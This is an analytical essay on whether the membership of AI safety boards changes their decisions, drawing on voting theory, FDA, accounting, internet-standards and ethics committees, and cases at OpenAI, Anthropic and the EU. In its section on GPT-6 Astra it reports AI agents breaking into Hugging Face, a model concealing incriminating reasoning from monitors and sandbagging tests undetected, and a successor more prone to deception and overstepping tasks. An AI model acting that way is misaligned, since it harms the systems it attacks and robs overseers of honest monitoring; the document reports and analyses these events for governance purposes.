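A panel drawn by lot would be a poor judge of whether a safeguard will survive an attack, but it would be better placed to say how much risk is worth taking. Sam Altman said in October 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. She cites a poll that found 63% of Americans want a pause, but people who answer polls seldom hear the best case for the other side first.

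Confidentiality is the obvious difficulty, because a review board sees unreleased models, security weaknesses and sometimes instructions that would help an attacker. Jurors show that randomly chosen people can keep secrets, but a court can punish a juror who talks, and few trials involve information useful for building a weapon. A company would want panel members to sign a confidentiality agreement and perhaps pass a background check. Some would refuse, and people who distrust AI companies would probably refuse most often. That would bring back the self-selection that choosing members by lot was meant to reduce.

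Time is a problem as well. An assembly usually needs several weekends, while a release decision may take days.

Both problems are smaller if the panel works before there is a model to discuss. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could ask a panel, for example, how large a rise in cyberattacks would outweigh the benefits of a better programming tool, and whether the answer changes if hospitals are among the likely victims. The panel could work from public information and hypothetical cases. The committee would then apply the panel's answers to the confidential test results and explain in writing where it departed from them. A few panel members willing to sign a confidentiality agreement could read a summary of the decision, with the dangerous details removed, and report whether the explanation was honest.

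The company would still have a lot of influence if it wrote the question and chose the experts, since a panel that hears only about cured diseases will reach a different answer from one that also hears about hospital ransomware. An outside organiser could do both instead. Getting the company to accept an answer it doesn't like would be harder. OpenAI's directors may lawfully ignore the panel, and they would also decide whether to hold another.

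## How membership changes decisions: models and evidence from other fields

A company's directors can ignore a citizens' panel, but they have to count each other's votes. Even so, appointing a new director often doesn't change the board's decision. Whether it does depends largely on whom the new director replaces and on the board's voting rule.

### The deciding vote

Suppose the five members of a safety review board put the chance of a new model causing serious harm at 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 8%. Each would release the model if the risk were below 5%.

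| Board | Estimates of the risk | Majority vote | If release must be unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 1, 2, 3, 6, 8% | Release, 3–2 | Delay |
| A member at 7% replaces the one at 2% | 1, 3, 6, 7, 8% | Delay, 3–2 | Delay |
| Board of four | 1, 2, 3, 6% | Release, 3–1 | Delay |
| Board of four plus a member at 8% | 1, 2, 3, 6, 8% | Release, 3–2 | Delay |

Replacing the member at 2% with one at 7% reverses the majority's decision, but replacing her with one at 4% doesn't, even though the new member thinks the model is twice as dangerous. Adding a member at 8% to the board of four narrows the margin without changing the decision. A company could therefore appoint a well-known critic who votes against every release and still release every model it wanted to.

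When members differ along a single scale like this, the middle member decides a majority vote, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. The middle member is at 3% on the original board and at 6% after the swap. Counting seats can miss this. When the board of four gains its fifth member, the share who would delay rises from a quarter to two-fifths, but the result doesn't change.

If release needs everyone's agreement, the most worried member decides, so the company would have to replace the members at both 6% and 8% to get its release. The least worried member decides if delay needs everyone's agreement. The default when a board is split therefore matters. OpenAI's committee has the power to delay a launch, which presumably means a launch goes ahead unless enough members agree to stop it.

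A board could also average its members' estimates instead of voting. The original five estimates average 4%, so the board would still release. If the most worried member said 20% instead of 8%, the average would rise to 6.4% and the board would delay, although a vote would still go 3–2 for release. Averaging gives a member with an extreme view more influence, but also a reason to exaggerate.

Members can agree on the size of a risk but disagree about how much risk to accept. A member who estimates 3% but tolerates only 2% will vote to delay. A company could therefore pick reviewers whose forecasts are typical of the field and still get unusually lenient votes.

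### Influence without a vote

A chair can sometimes determine the result just by setting the order of the votes. Suppose three members must choose among releasing a model, releasing it to a few customers, and delaying it.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Release | Limited release | Delay |
| Security expert | Limited release | Delay | Release |
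| Economist | Delay | Release | Limited release |

The economist would rather wait, but she prefers release to limited release because she expects criminals to get the model either way and thinks everyone else might as well benefit. Two of the three members prefer release to limited release, two prefer limited release to delay, and two prefer delay to release. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option she saves for last will win. Preferences rarely form a cycle like this, but a chair can get a similar result by leaving an option off the agenda.

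Whoever drafts the question also has some influence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, a study of those votes from 2010 to 2021, notes that the wording varied substantially even between questions on the same regulatory issue, which may have affected the answers. The same AI safety board could likewise split differently on "Is this model safe enough to release?" and "Is there a reason to delay this release?"

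Members' votes also depend on what they have heard. A reviewer who would put a model's risk at 7% after reading about a failed test might say 3% if the company's briefing left out the test. On the board of five, that omission would have the same effect as replacing her. Information that one member has may also never reach the others. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups to pick the best of three candidates. Most groups chose correctly when everyone had all the facts, but most chose wrongly when the researchers scattered the facts in the best candidate's favour among the members. People mainly discussed facts they all already had. An outsider appointed by a company for her unusual knowledge may therefore have trouble getting the board to discuss it.

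#### Group polarisation

Discussion can also move people further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie demonstrated this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). Small groups of residents from liberal Boulder, Colorado, and separate groups from conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in answers people gave privately. Opinions within each group had also become more alike.

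The usual explanation is that members of a group that leans one way hear more arguments for that side and want each other's approval. A staff safety group whose members all chose to work at an AI company could become more confident about a release simply by talking it over. A board of people who already fear AI could become more afraid in the same way. Polarisation isn't inevitable, though. The Colorado groups had no experts or moderator, and polarisation seems to be weaker when organisers provide balanced information and a trained facilitator, as citizens' assemblies usually do.

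One member can also sway the others. *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (Boyd, Epstein and Martin, 2010) studied US appeals courts, which assign judges to panels of three more or less at random. In sex discrimination cases, male judges were more likely to side with the person alleging discrimination when a woman sat on the panel. The random assignment makes this better causal evidence than anything available for committees of experts. But the paper examined 13 areas of law and found a consistent effect in only that one. The women may have been persuasive because their colleagues thought they knew something relevant. If so, a former hospital administrator might sway an AI board on ransomware, but not much on whether a model can design a pathogen.

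### Does a varied board judge better?

The oldest argument for relying on a group's judgement comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that *n* people vote on a question with a right answer, that *n* is odd, and that each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

*chance that the majority is right = the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k greater than n/2*

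Here *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. As the group grows, the figure approaches 100%. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right just 32% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further.

The assumption of independence is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose everyone on a board relies on the company's safety tests, which mislead them in one case in five, perhaps because the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Each member is right 80% of the time when the tests are sound and 30% when they mislead, so she is still right 70% of the time. But because the members now tend to be wrong together, a majority of five is right 79% of the time instead of 84%, and expanding the board to 101 members raises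 this only to 80%.

Now suppose the board replaces two of the five with people who use other evidence, such as records of how earlier models behaved after release. If their errors are independent and they too are right 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy rises to 81%. If they are right only 65% of the time, the board does about as well as before, and at 60% its accuracy falls to 76%. In this example, members who use different evidence can be about five percentage points less accurate than the people they replace without making the board worse. That margin depends on the invented numbers, but the example shows why a slightly weaker expert can improve a board and a much weaker one probably won't.

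This kind of variety differs from descriptive representation, since two engineers of the same age and background may make different mistakes. A board that matches the population might have more varied evidence, but only if its members' experience is relevant to the question. The jury theorem doesn't apply to how much risk society should accept, because that question has no right answer of the kind Condorcet assumed.

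#### Diversity against ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). They simulated people searching for the highest of 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random height between 0 and 100. Each searcher used three step sizes. A searcher with steps of 3, 7 and 10, for example, checked the points that many places ahead, moved whenever one was higher, and stopped when none of the three was. In a group, the next searcher continued from there.

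Hong and Page compared the ten searchers who did best alone with ten picked at random. The random group reached points about two units higher on average. The best searchers had similar step sizes, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random group beats the best individuals.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem's pool of searchers is so large that the group of "best" searchers consists of copies of the single best one, which all get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page had already assumed that wherever one searcher gets stuck, another in the pool can find a better solution. Thompson concluded that the theorem, once its errors were fixed, added little to its assumptions. She also thought the simulation showed that random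 search is useful, which computer scientists already knew, rather than that diversity is.

Her criticism is convincing against the theorem's use in debates about real committees, because nobody proposes a board of ten identical people. The simulation is harder to dismiss, but its result depends on the landscape's heights being random. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) with smoother landscapes, on which a method that works for one problem tends to work for similar ones. The best individuals then often beat the random group. Expertise helps when past success predicts future success, which it barely does on a random landscape.

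Every searcher in the simulation can also see immediately whether a new point is higher. Members of a review board can't see which of two decisions is safer, and they may disagree about it for years. The simulation is a better match for people who test safeguards by trying to break them, because a successful attack is obvious to everyone and attackers with different habits will try different things. Hong and Page's result is therefore a better argument for diversity among these testers than among board members who vote.

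The case for expertise requires that someone can identify the experts and that their skill applies to the question. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust mainly when the environment is regular and people get good feedback on their judgements. A specialist in bypassing a chatbot's safeguards learns within minutes whether an attack worked. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting AI catastrophes. An AI company therefore has good reason to let specialists judge whether its safeguards can be bypassed, and less reason to defer to a small group of them on predictions of catastrophe.

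### Drug committees and financial ties

The FDA's committees are the best studied. Like safety review boards, they have specialists judge whether a company's product is safe enough, and the FDA publishes how each member voted. Researchers have mostly asked whether members with financial ties to drug companies vote differently.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest. The analysis of votes covered 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 of these meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed any outcome.

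They also compared members who had conflicts of interest with members at the same meeting who had none, so both groups were judging the same drug on the same evidence. Members with any conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). Oddly, members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for it. For ties to the drug's own sponsor, the researchers found no clear effect, but they had only 11 usable meetings, and the confidence interval ran from 61% less likely to 39% more likely.

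The FDA, however, saw no evidence in the same numbers that members were protecting their incomes, because a member who takes money from one company and votes for its competitor's drug is voting against her own financial interest. The agency then paid for a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which repeated the analysis with 172 meetings and found no sign that a financial interest made members more likely to vote in favor of that interest.

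Lurie and colleagues had suggested that ties to any company might indicate a generally favourable attitude to industry. Banning fees should help if the fees change experts' opinions, but if companies hire experts who already like their products, a ban would leave the same friendly experts on the committee without the disclosure that identifies them. Both sides had a stake in the answer, because Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure.

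#### A larger study

Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed far more data in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. The table converts her odds ratios to percentages, assuming that a member with no ties has a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor.

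| Financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Member of the sponsor's advisory boards only | 4.97 | 83% |

Earlier researchers may have missed this pattern because they didn't separate exclusive ties from mixed ones. Someone who advises only one company has more to lose by offending it than someone who advises several, and may also have come to share its outlook. Pham-Kanter's statistical controls can't show which explanation is right, because companies choose their advisers and so financial ties aren't randomly assigned.

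Even a clear bias in one member rarely decides a vote. When a committee of eleven votes on a drug and the other ten members are each equally likely to vote yes or no, those ten split 5–5 about a quarter of the time. Raising the eleventh member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60% therefore raises the drug's chance of a majority by only about 2.5 percentage points. If the other ten each have an 80% chance of voting yes, the same change adds about 0.25 points.

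Several members with the same tie can matter much more. In 2005 a committee considered whether three painkillers should stay on the market. Lurie and colleagues report that people who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for people without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. The meeting was not part of their study, and they already knew about it from press reports, so it isn't typical.

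#### What happened when the FDA excluded them

James Cooper and Joseph Golec think that strict conflict-of-interest rules do harm by excluding the most knowledgeable people. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), they found a weak link between conflicts and approval votes under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but the opposite link under a broader definition. Members' level of expertise explained their votes better than conflicts did under either definition.

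Cooper and Golec's most useful evidence comes from a law that effectively removed members with conflicts of interest from the FDA's advisory committees. They report that average expertise then fell sharply and that members became more likely to vote for approval, contrary to what critics of the drug industry would have expected. Because Congress imposed the change on every committee, this is better causal evidence than comparing individual members. But the drugs that came before the committees, and the FDA's reasons for consulting them, may have changed too. Some of the extra approvals may also have been right, so the increase doesn't establish that the committees' judgment got worse.

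An earlier report by the same researchers did try to measure accuracy. According to Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015), committees that included members with conflicts agreed more often with the FDA's final decision and with the stock market's predictions. Neither benchmark is ideal. The FDA hears the committee's advice before it decides, so agreement may reflect the committee's influence. Investors try to predict approval rather than safety.

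In a later review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand found mixed evidence that members' conflicts affect votes. The pattern was much stronger among members of the public who speak at the meetings but have no vote. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* reports that 43% of public speakers at 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023 reported a conflict. Companies may simply help people who already like a drug to attend, and it is unclear whether the speeches change any votes. Still, a committee with strict rules for its members could hear most of its outside evidence from people whose interests it checks less carefully.

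Members who speak for patients can also have indirect ties to drug companies. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that drug companies fund some of the groups they belong to, but that the FDA has paid less attention to these members than to its scientists.

#### How far drug committees resemble AI boards

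The FDA chooses its own advisers, and the company that makes the drug can't remove them. AI companies or their directors usually choose their reviewers. Employees on a staff safety group get nearly all their income from the company, so they are closer to Pham-Kanter's members with exclusive ties than to an academic who advises several companies. Her results suggest, but don't prove, that a reviewer who also works for OpenAI's competitors may be less of a worry than one who works only for OpenAI. But a reviewer who works for several companies would learn secrets that the others would want.

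Share ownership may also matter more at an AI company than at a drug company. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, looked at most of the FDA's drug committee meetings in 2006 and found that they had little effect on the share prices of the companies involved. A member who owned some shares therefore had little to gain from her vote. But the sample had only ten meetings on particular drugs, the FDA supported the work, and a change in share price doesn't capture future consulting fees. Delaying an AI company's main model could also cost its shareholders far more than delaying one of the dozens of products a large drug company sells.

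Both kinds of committee have little power to bind the organisations they advise. The FDA usually follows its committees, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that when the two disagreed, the agency was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. The agency also consulted them less often over time. OpenAI's executives can likewise overrule their Safety Advisory Group or consult it less often, and a better membership wouldn't prevent that.

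### Bankers on an accounting board

Members' careers may influence a standard even when nobody has a current conflict of interest. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a small private body that writes accounting rules for American companies. A foundation's trustees appoint the board's members, who give up their previous jobs. For much of the board's history, organisations representing groups such as auditors elected the trustees.

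Accountants have long disagreed about how to value what a company owns. A company that bought an office for $1 million thirty years ago can record that price, which anyone can verify but tells investors little about what the office is worth now. Or it can record today's "fair value", perhaps $5 million, which is more useful to investors but depends on an estimate. Accountants call being easy to verify "reliability" and being useful to investors "relevance".

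*Towards an understanding of the role of standard setters in standard setting* (Allen and Ramanna, 2013) relates the backgrounds of members of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), and of commissioners at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, to the standards FASB proposed. FASB members who had worked in financial services tended to propose standards that gave up some reliability for relevance, partly because they favoured fair-value accounting. Members affiliated with the Democratic Party tended to make the opposite trade-off, but only when the analysis excluded financial-services background. Party and career probably overlapped, so this result is weak evidence that party affiliation itself affected the proposals.

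With so few people on the board, one energetic member could have produced the whole pattern. Allen and Ramanna checked for this by repeating the analysis without each standard setter in turn, and the results held. They couldn't rule out that the trustees chose financiers because investors already wanted fair values. In that case, a board of auditors might have written similar rules under the same pressure. The study is therefore better evidence that careers and proposals are linked than that changing the members would have changed the rules.

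The comparison fits SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, better than it fits JTC 21, whose experts mostly keep their jobs. SAFA would face a similar trade-off when it picks tests. A benchmark score is easy to reproduce but may reveal little about real attacks, while an expert's assessment of a model may be more informative but harder to check. Members who built benchmarks for a living would probably prefer benchmarks. A rule against owning AI shares wouldn't change that preference, but appointing people from more than one profession might.

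### Companies and slower internet standards

Members with money at stake can also affect how long a decision takes. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that let computers exchange data over the internet. Academics and government researchers dominated it in the 1980s. Anyone can join its working groups, which aim for "rough consensus". Each group's chair decides when the group has reached it.

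Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, began with a model of why such groups are slow. Each member has a design of her own, which may improve from one round to the next. The member with the best design offers the others concessions, such as a cheap licence for her patents, and everyone must agree. A member whose design loses will accept if:

*her benefit from the proposed standard + the value of the concessions to her ≥ the value to her of holding out for another round*

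Some delay is useful because it gives the group time to find a better design. But if the winner stands to make a lot of money and concessions are expensive, members hold out longer than the search justifies. As on the invented safety board, a unanimity rule lets each member block a decision, whether to prevent harm or to bargain for her own product.

To test this, Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups considered between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that their writers had revised at least once. He measured each group's commercial participation by the share of company addresses on its mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". Busy or badly run groups are slow whoever belongs to them, so he compared standards with documents that the same groups published for information only. Both go through the same process, but companies have little reason to fight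 over a document that the IETF doesn't endorse.

Each additional percentage point of commercial participation lengthened the wait for a standard by 7.8 days, relative to the informational documents. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies roughly eight extra months. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents within a single working group, and to 4.2 days when he looked only at standards. The lowest estimate implies about four extra months, so the eight-month figure depends heavily on the informational documents being a fair comparison. The effect was largest for software applications, where companies were bringing out new products. The final version of the paper, Simcoe (2012), reached the same general conclusion.

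Companies chose to join the working groups whose subject mattered to their business, and Simcoe used their presence mainly as a sign of how much money was at stake. Replacing the company engineers with academics might therefore not have sped up the standards. Those with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors had less to bargain with, although the difference was less certain among standards from the same working group.

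The comparison with AI standards is also limited because every maker of network equipment benefits once a common standard exists, even if it preferred another one. A company that sells high-risk AI may prefer no safety standard to a strict one, so it could gain from delay itself. But a harmonised standard gives companies a convenient way to comply with the AI Act, so those that want to sell in Europe have a reason to finish it. JTC 21 is late, but Commission officials have blamed a shortage of expertise, and Simcoe's findings aren't enough to show that its company members are responsible instead.

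### Outsiders on research ethics boards

US research ethics boards, which must include a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution, are the closest test of what happens when experts have to admit a member of the public. For *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards* (2012), Charles Lidz and colleagues recorded board meetings at American medical centres. They found that these community members played a secondary part in most reviews and that the scientists did most of the talking.

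The researchers measured participation rather than outcomes, and observed existing boards without assigning anyone to them. A quiet member may still affect a decision, since scientists might explain a study's risks more carefully when a non-scientist is listening. Or the boards may have picked agreeable people who would have said little anywhere. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give similar studies to boards with and without community members and compare the decisions.

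Some community members on ethics boards aren't much like the people they represent. In *Community Member's Perspective* (2020), Brian Butcher describes how he came to represent the public on the ethics board of Ochsner, a hospital group in Louisiana. He was a research scientist for more than 50 years and had served on ethics boards as a scientist for 25 of them. He considered his scientific knowledge an advantage that many other community members lacked, and it probably helped him follow the discussion. But a patient deciding whether to join a drug trial might struggle with a consent form that he would find clear.

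An AI company that wanted an outsider on its safety board would face the same choice. A retired machine learning professor could question the test results from her first meeting, but she would probably share many of the staff's assumptions. A school administrator or a nurse would bring different assumptions, but would need time, and perhaps her own adviser, to use them. Such members can also be hard to keep. *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees*, based on answers from 84 committee chairs, reports that community representatives were especially hard to retain.

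## What decisions by AI bodies show

AI bodies have published no voting records comparable to the 15,739 FDA votes that Pham-Kanter analysed. Researchers therefore have to study cases one at a time to learn whether membership affects these bodies' decisions, and the public usually knows the result but not who argued for what. The main exception is OpenAI's board in November 2023, whose split became public within days.

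### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair.

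OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left before the autumn and nobody replaced them. On a board of nine, the four directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive that November would have needed a fifth vote. Nobody knows how the three who left would have voted, so their departures may have made no difference, but this is the clearest case in which a change of membership could have changed an AI company's decision.

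The dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned. Altman returned to a board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Fortune (2023) noted that Summers might lack Altman's technical knowledge but shared some of his optimism about AI.

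The board's membership explains Altman's dismissal better than it explains the reversal of that decision, because most boards would have given way if nearly all their staff were about to leave. Even the dismissal may have had little to do with the directors' opinions about AI. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and hadn't told it in advance about the release of ChatGPT. Directors who thought AI was safe might also fire a chief executive they believed had misled them. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had an interest in that finding, but it matches what the old board announced at the time.

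It is also hard to learn much by comparing the boards before and after, because the decision changed the membership. Three of the four directors who voted against Altman lost their seats as a result, so the later board's support for him was partly a consequence of the dispute. D'Angelo, the fourth, kept his seat and now sits on the Safety and Security Committee.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It had placed the model at the Critical threshold for cyber capability, a level no earlier model had reached. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the Safety and Security Committee has the final say on releases such as this one. If so, the committee at least allowed the release. Whether its members voted, and how, isn't public.

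OpenAI did publish its own reasons in *Path to Astra* (2026), which concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the systems around a test instead of solving the assigned task, as its agents had done in July when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

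OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, added that Astra had received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal programming tasks. But it reported that Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

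Competent reviewers could disagree about whether Astra's clean record in the tests was a sign of better behaviour, since a model that had become better at hiding its reasoning might also have recognised the tests. OpenAI responded that the worrying results came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That response is reasonable, but a committee member could also have wanted more testing before accepting it, and there is no public record of whether any member did.

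In a letter to Altman on 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked why, just weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had released a model that it knew was better at evading monitoring. He also asked when the committee had learned of the agents' break-ins, and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. He wanted answers by 24 September.

When the committee learned of the incidents could matter more than who sat on it. Blumenthal's letter cites outside researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts by the agents on an abandoned German website and suggested that OpenAI knew of this by June. If the executives didn't tell the committee until much later, different members would have had the same incomplete information.

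Factors other than the committee's membership could explain the release equally well. The test results might have persuaded most committees, especially since OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The US government had also reviewed the model, in a process that Altman called voluntary (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). If the government's reviewers raised no serious objection, that would have reassured committee members of almost any outlook.

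The committee's members have added little in public. According to Сизов, Zico Kolter, the chair, had not commented on the recent incidents by 11 September, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what he thought of its approach to safety after them. Christiano wrote in a long statement when he joined that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He joined six days after the release, so his statement does not show how the committee reached its decision on Astra.

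### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what a task allowed. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

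A four-member committee allowed Astra's release on 3 September. Christiano joined on 9 September, and by the end of the month OpenAI had shelved Astra's successor. The OpenAI Foundation had presented his appointment as strengthening its governance with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", but the timing alone does not establish that he influenced the decision.

The dates are weak evidence, though. If a delay needs a majority, a fifth member who favours delay changes the result only when the other four are split 2–2. GPT-6.1 Astra also did badly on the tests, so the old committee might have stopped it too.

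The committee may not have taken part in the decision. Jain, who explained it publicly, works for the company, and executives could have dropped the model before the question reached the directors. In November OpenAI cited the decision as an example of how it manages risk. It said the committee oversees the company's risk determinations, which the staff safety group may review, but oversight could mean approving each decision in advance or reading about it afterwards.

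Pressure on OpenAI might have produced the same result whoever sat on the committee. The company was still dealing with the Hugging Face incident and the senator's questions. Some of the pressure came from inside, as Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Releasing a model that had failed the company's own tests would have been hard to defend to the senator or to those employees. Jackson credits OpenAI with a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

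On 17 November OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two newer models. A system card normally accompanies a release, so the company seems to have been ready to release a successor about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The September decision therefore looks more like a response to one model's faults than a lasting change in how much risk the company would accept. The timing could also mean that someone on the committee insisted on fixes and got them.

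### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

An early version of the policy required the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving changes. If that rule still applied, the trustees heard about the rewrite before it took effect. Kahn describes them as advising Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks, and the rewrite was plainly one of these. Neither the company nor the trust appears to have published the trustees' advice or said whether they agreed with one another.

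Two of the founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had left a month earlier, and the trust might have resisted if they had stayed. But Anthropic probably worked on a change of this size for months, so the two may have seen a draft and supported it. The trust also could not veto the policy, and its strongest response would have been to replace directors.

Competition is at least as good an explanation, and the new rule refers to it. A company that expects its rivals to continue even if it stops has a reason to drop a promise to stop, whoever its trustees are. Knowing when the trustees first saw a draft and what each of them said about it would help distinguish between the two explanations.

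### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies that build general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document them and respect copyright law. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms these models could cause. A Code of Practice explains how to meet these requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show they comply with the Act.

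#### Who wrote it and who had access

The Commission's AI Office invited applications in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the process, including model providers, smaller companies, rights holders, academics and civil society groups. The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups, looking for expertise and independence and taking account of gender and geography. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the Oxford interview study of standards experts, was a vice-chair of the group on assessing risks.

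The 13 chairs wrote the text, and the 1,000 participants commented on it. The chairs' interests therefore mattered more than the balance among the participants, whereas balance matters more on a standards committee where members vote. In a two-hour online meeting, 1,000 people with equal speaking time would each get about seven seconds.

Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl investigated the process in April 2025, when the third draft was out. They concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process" and that the companies had lobbied the Commission to weaken the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

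In its description of the process, the Commission doesn't deny holding separate workshops for providers. It calls the providers the code's main addressees, invites them to inform each round of drafting, and promises to share minutes with the other participants. Article 56 of the AI Act gives this some support, since it lets the AI Office invite all model providers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Both sides therefore agree that access was unequal, but they disagree about whether it should have been. Companies bound by a rule can usefully explain what it would take to follow it, but they don't need to meet the chairs without their critics to do that.

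#### What changed between drafts

The treatment of discrimination is a useful test, because companies and civil society groups had different reasons to care about it.

| Version | Date | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks |
| Second draft | December 2024 | On the main list |
| Third draft | March 2025 | On a list of further risks to consider |
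| Final text | July 2025 | Not one of four named risks, but providers must consider fundamental rights when looking for others |

Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested against the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights. The final text partly met their objection. Providers must assess four named risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

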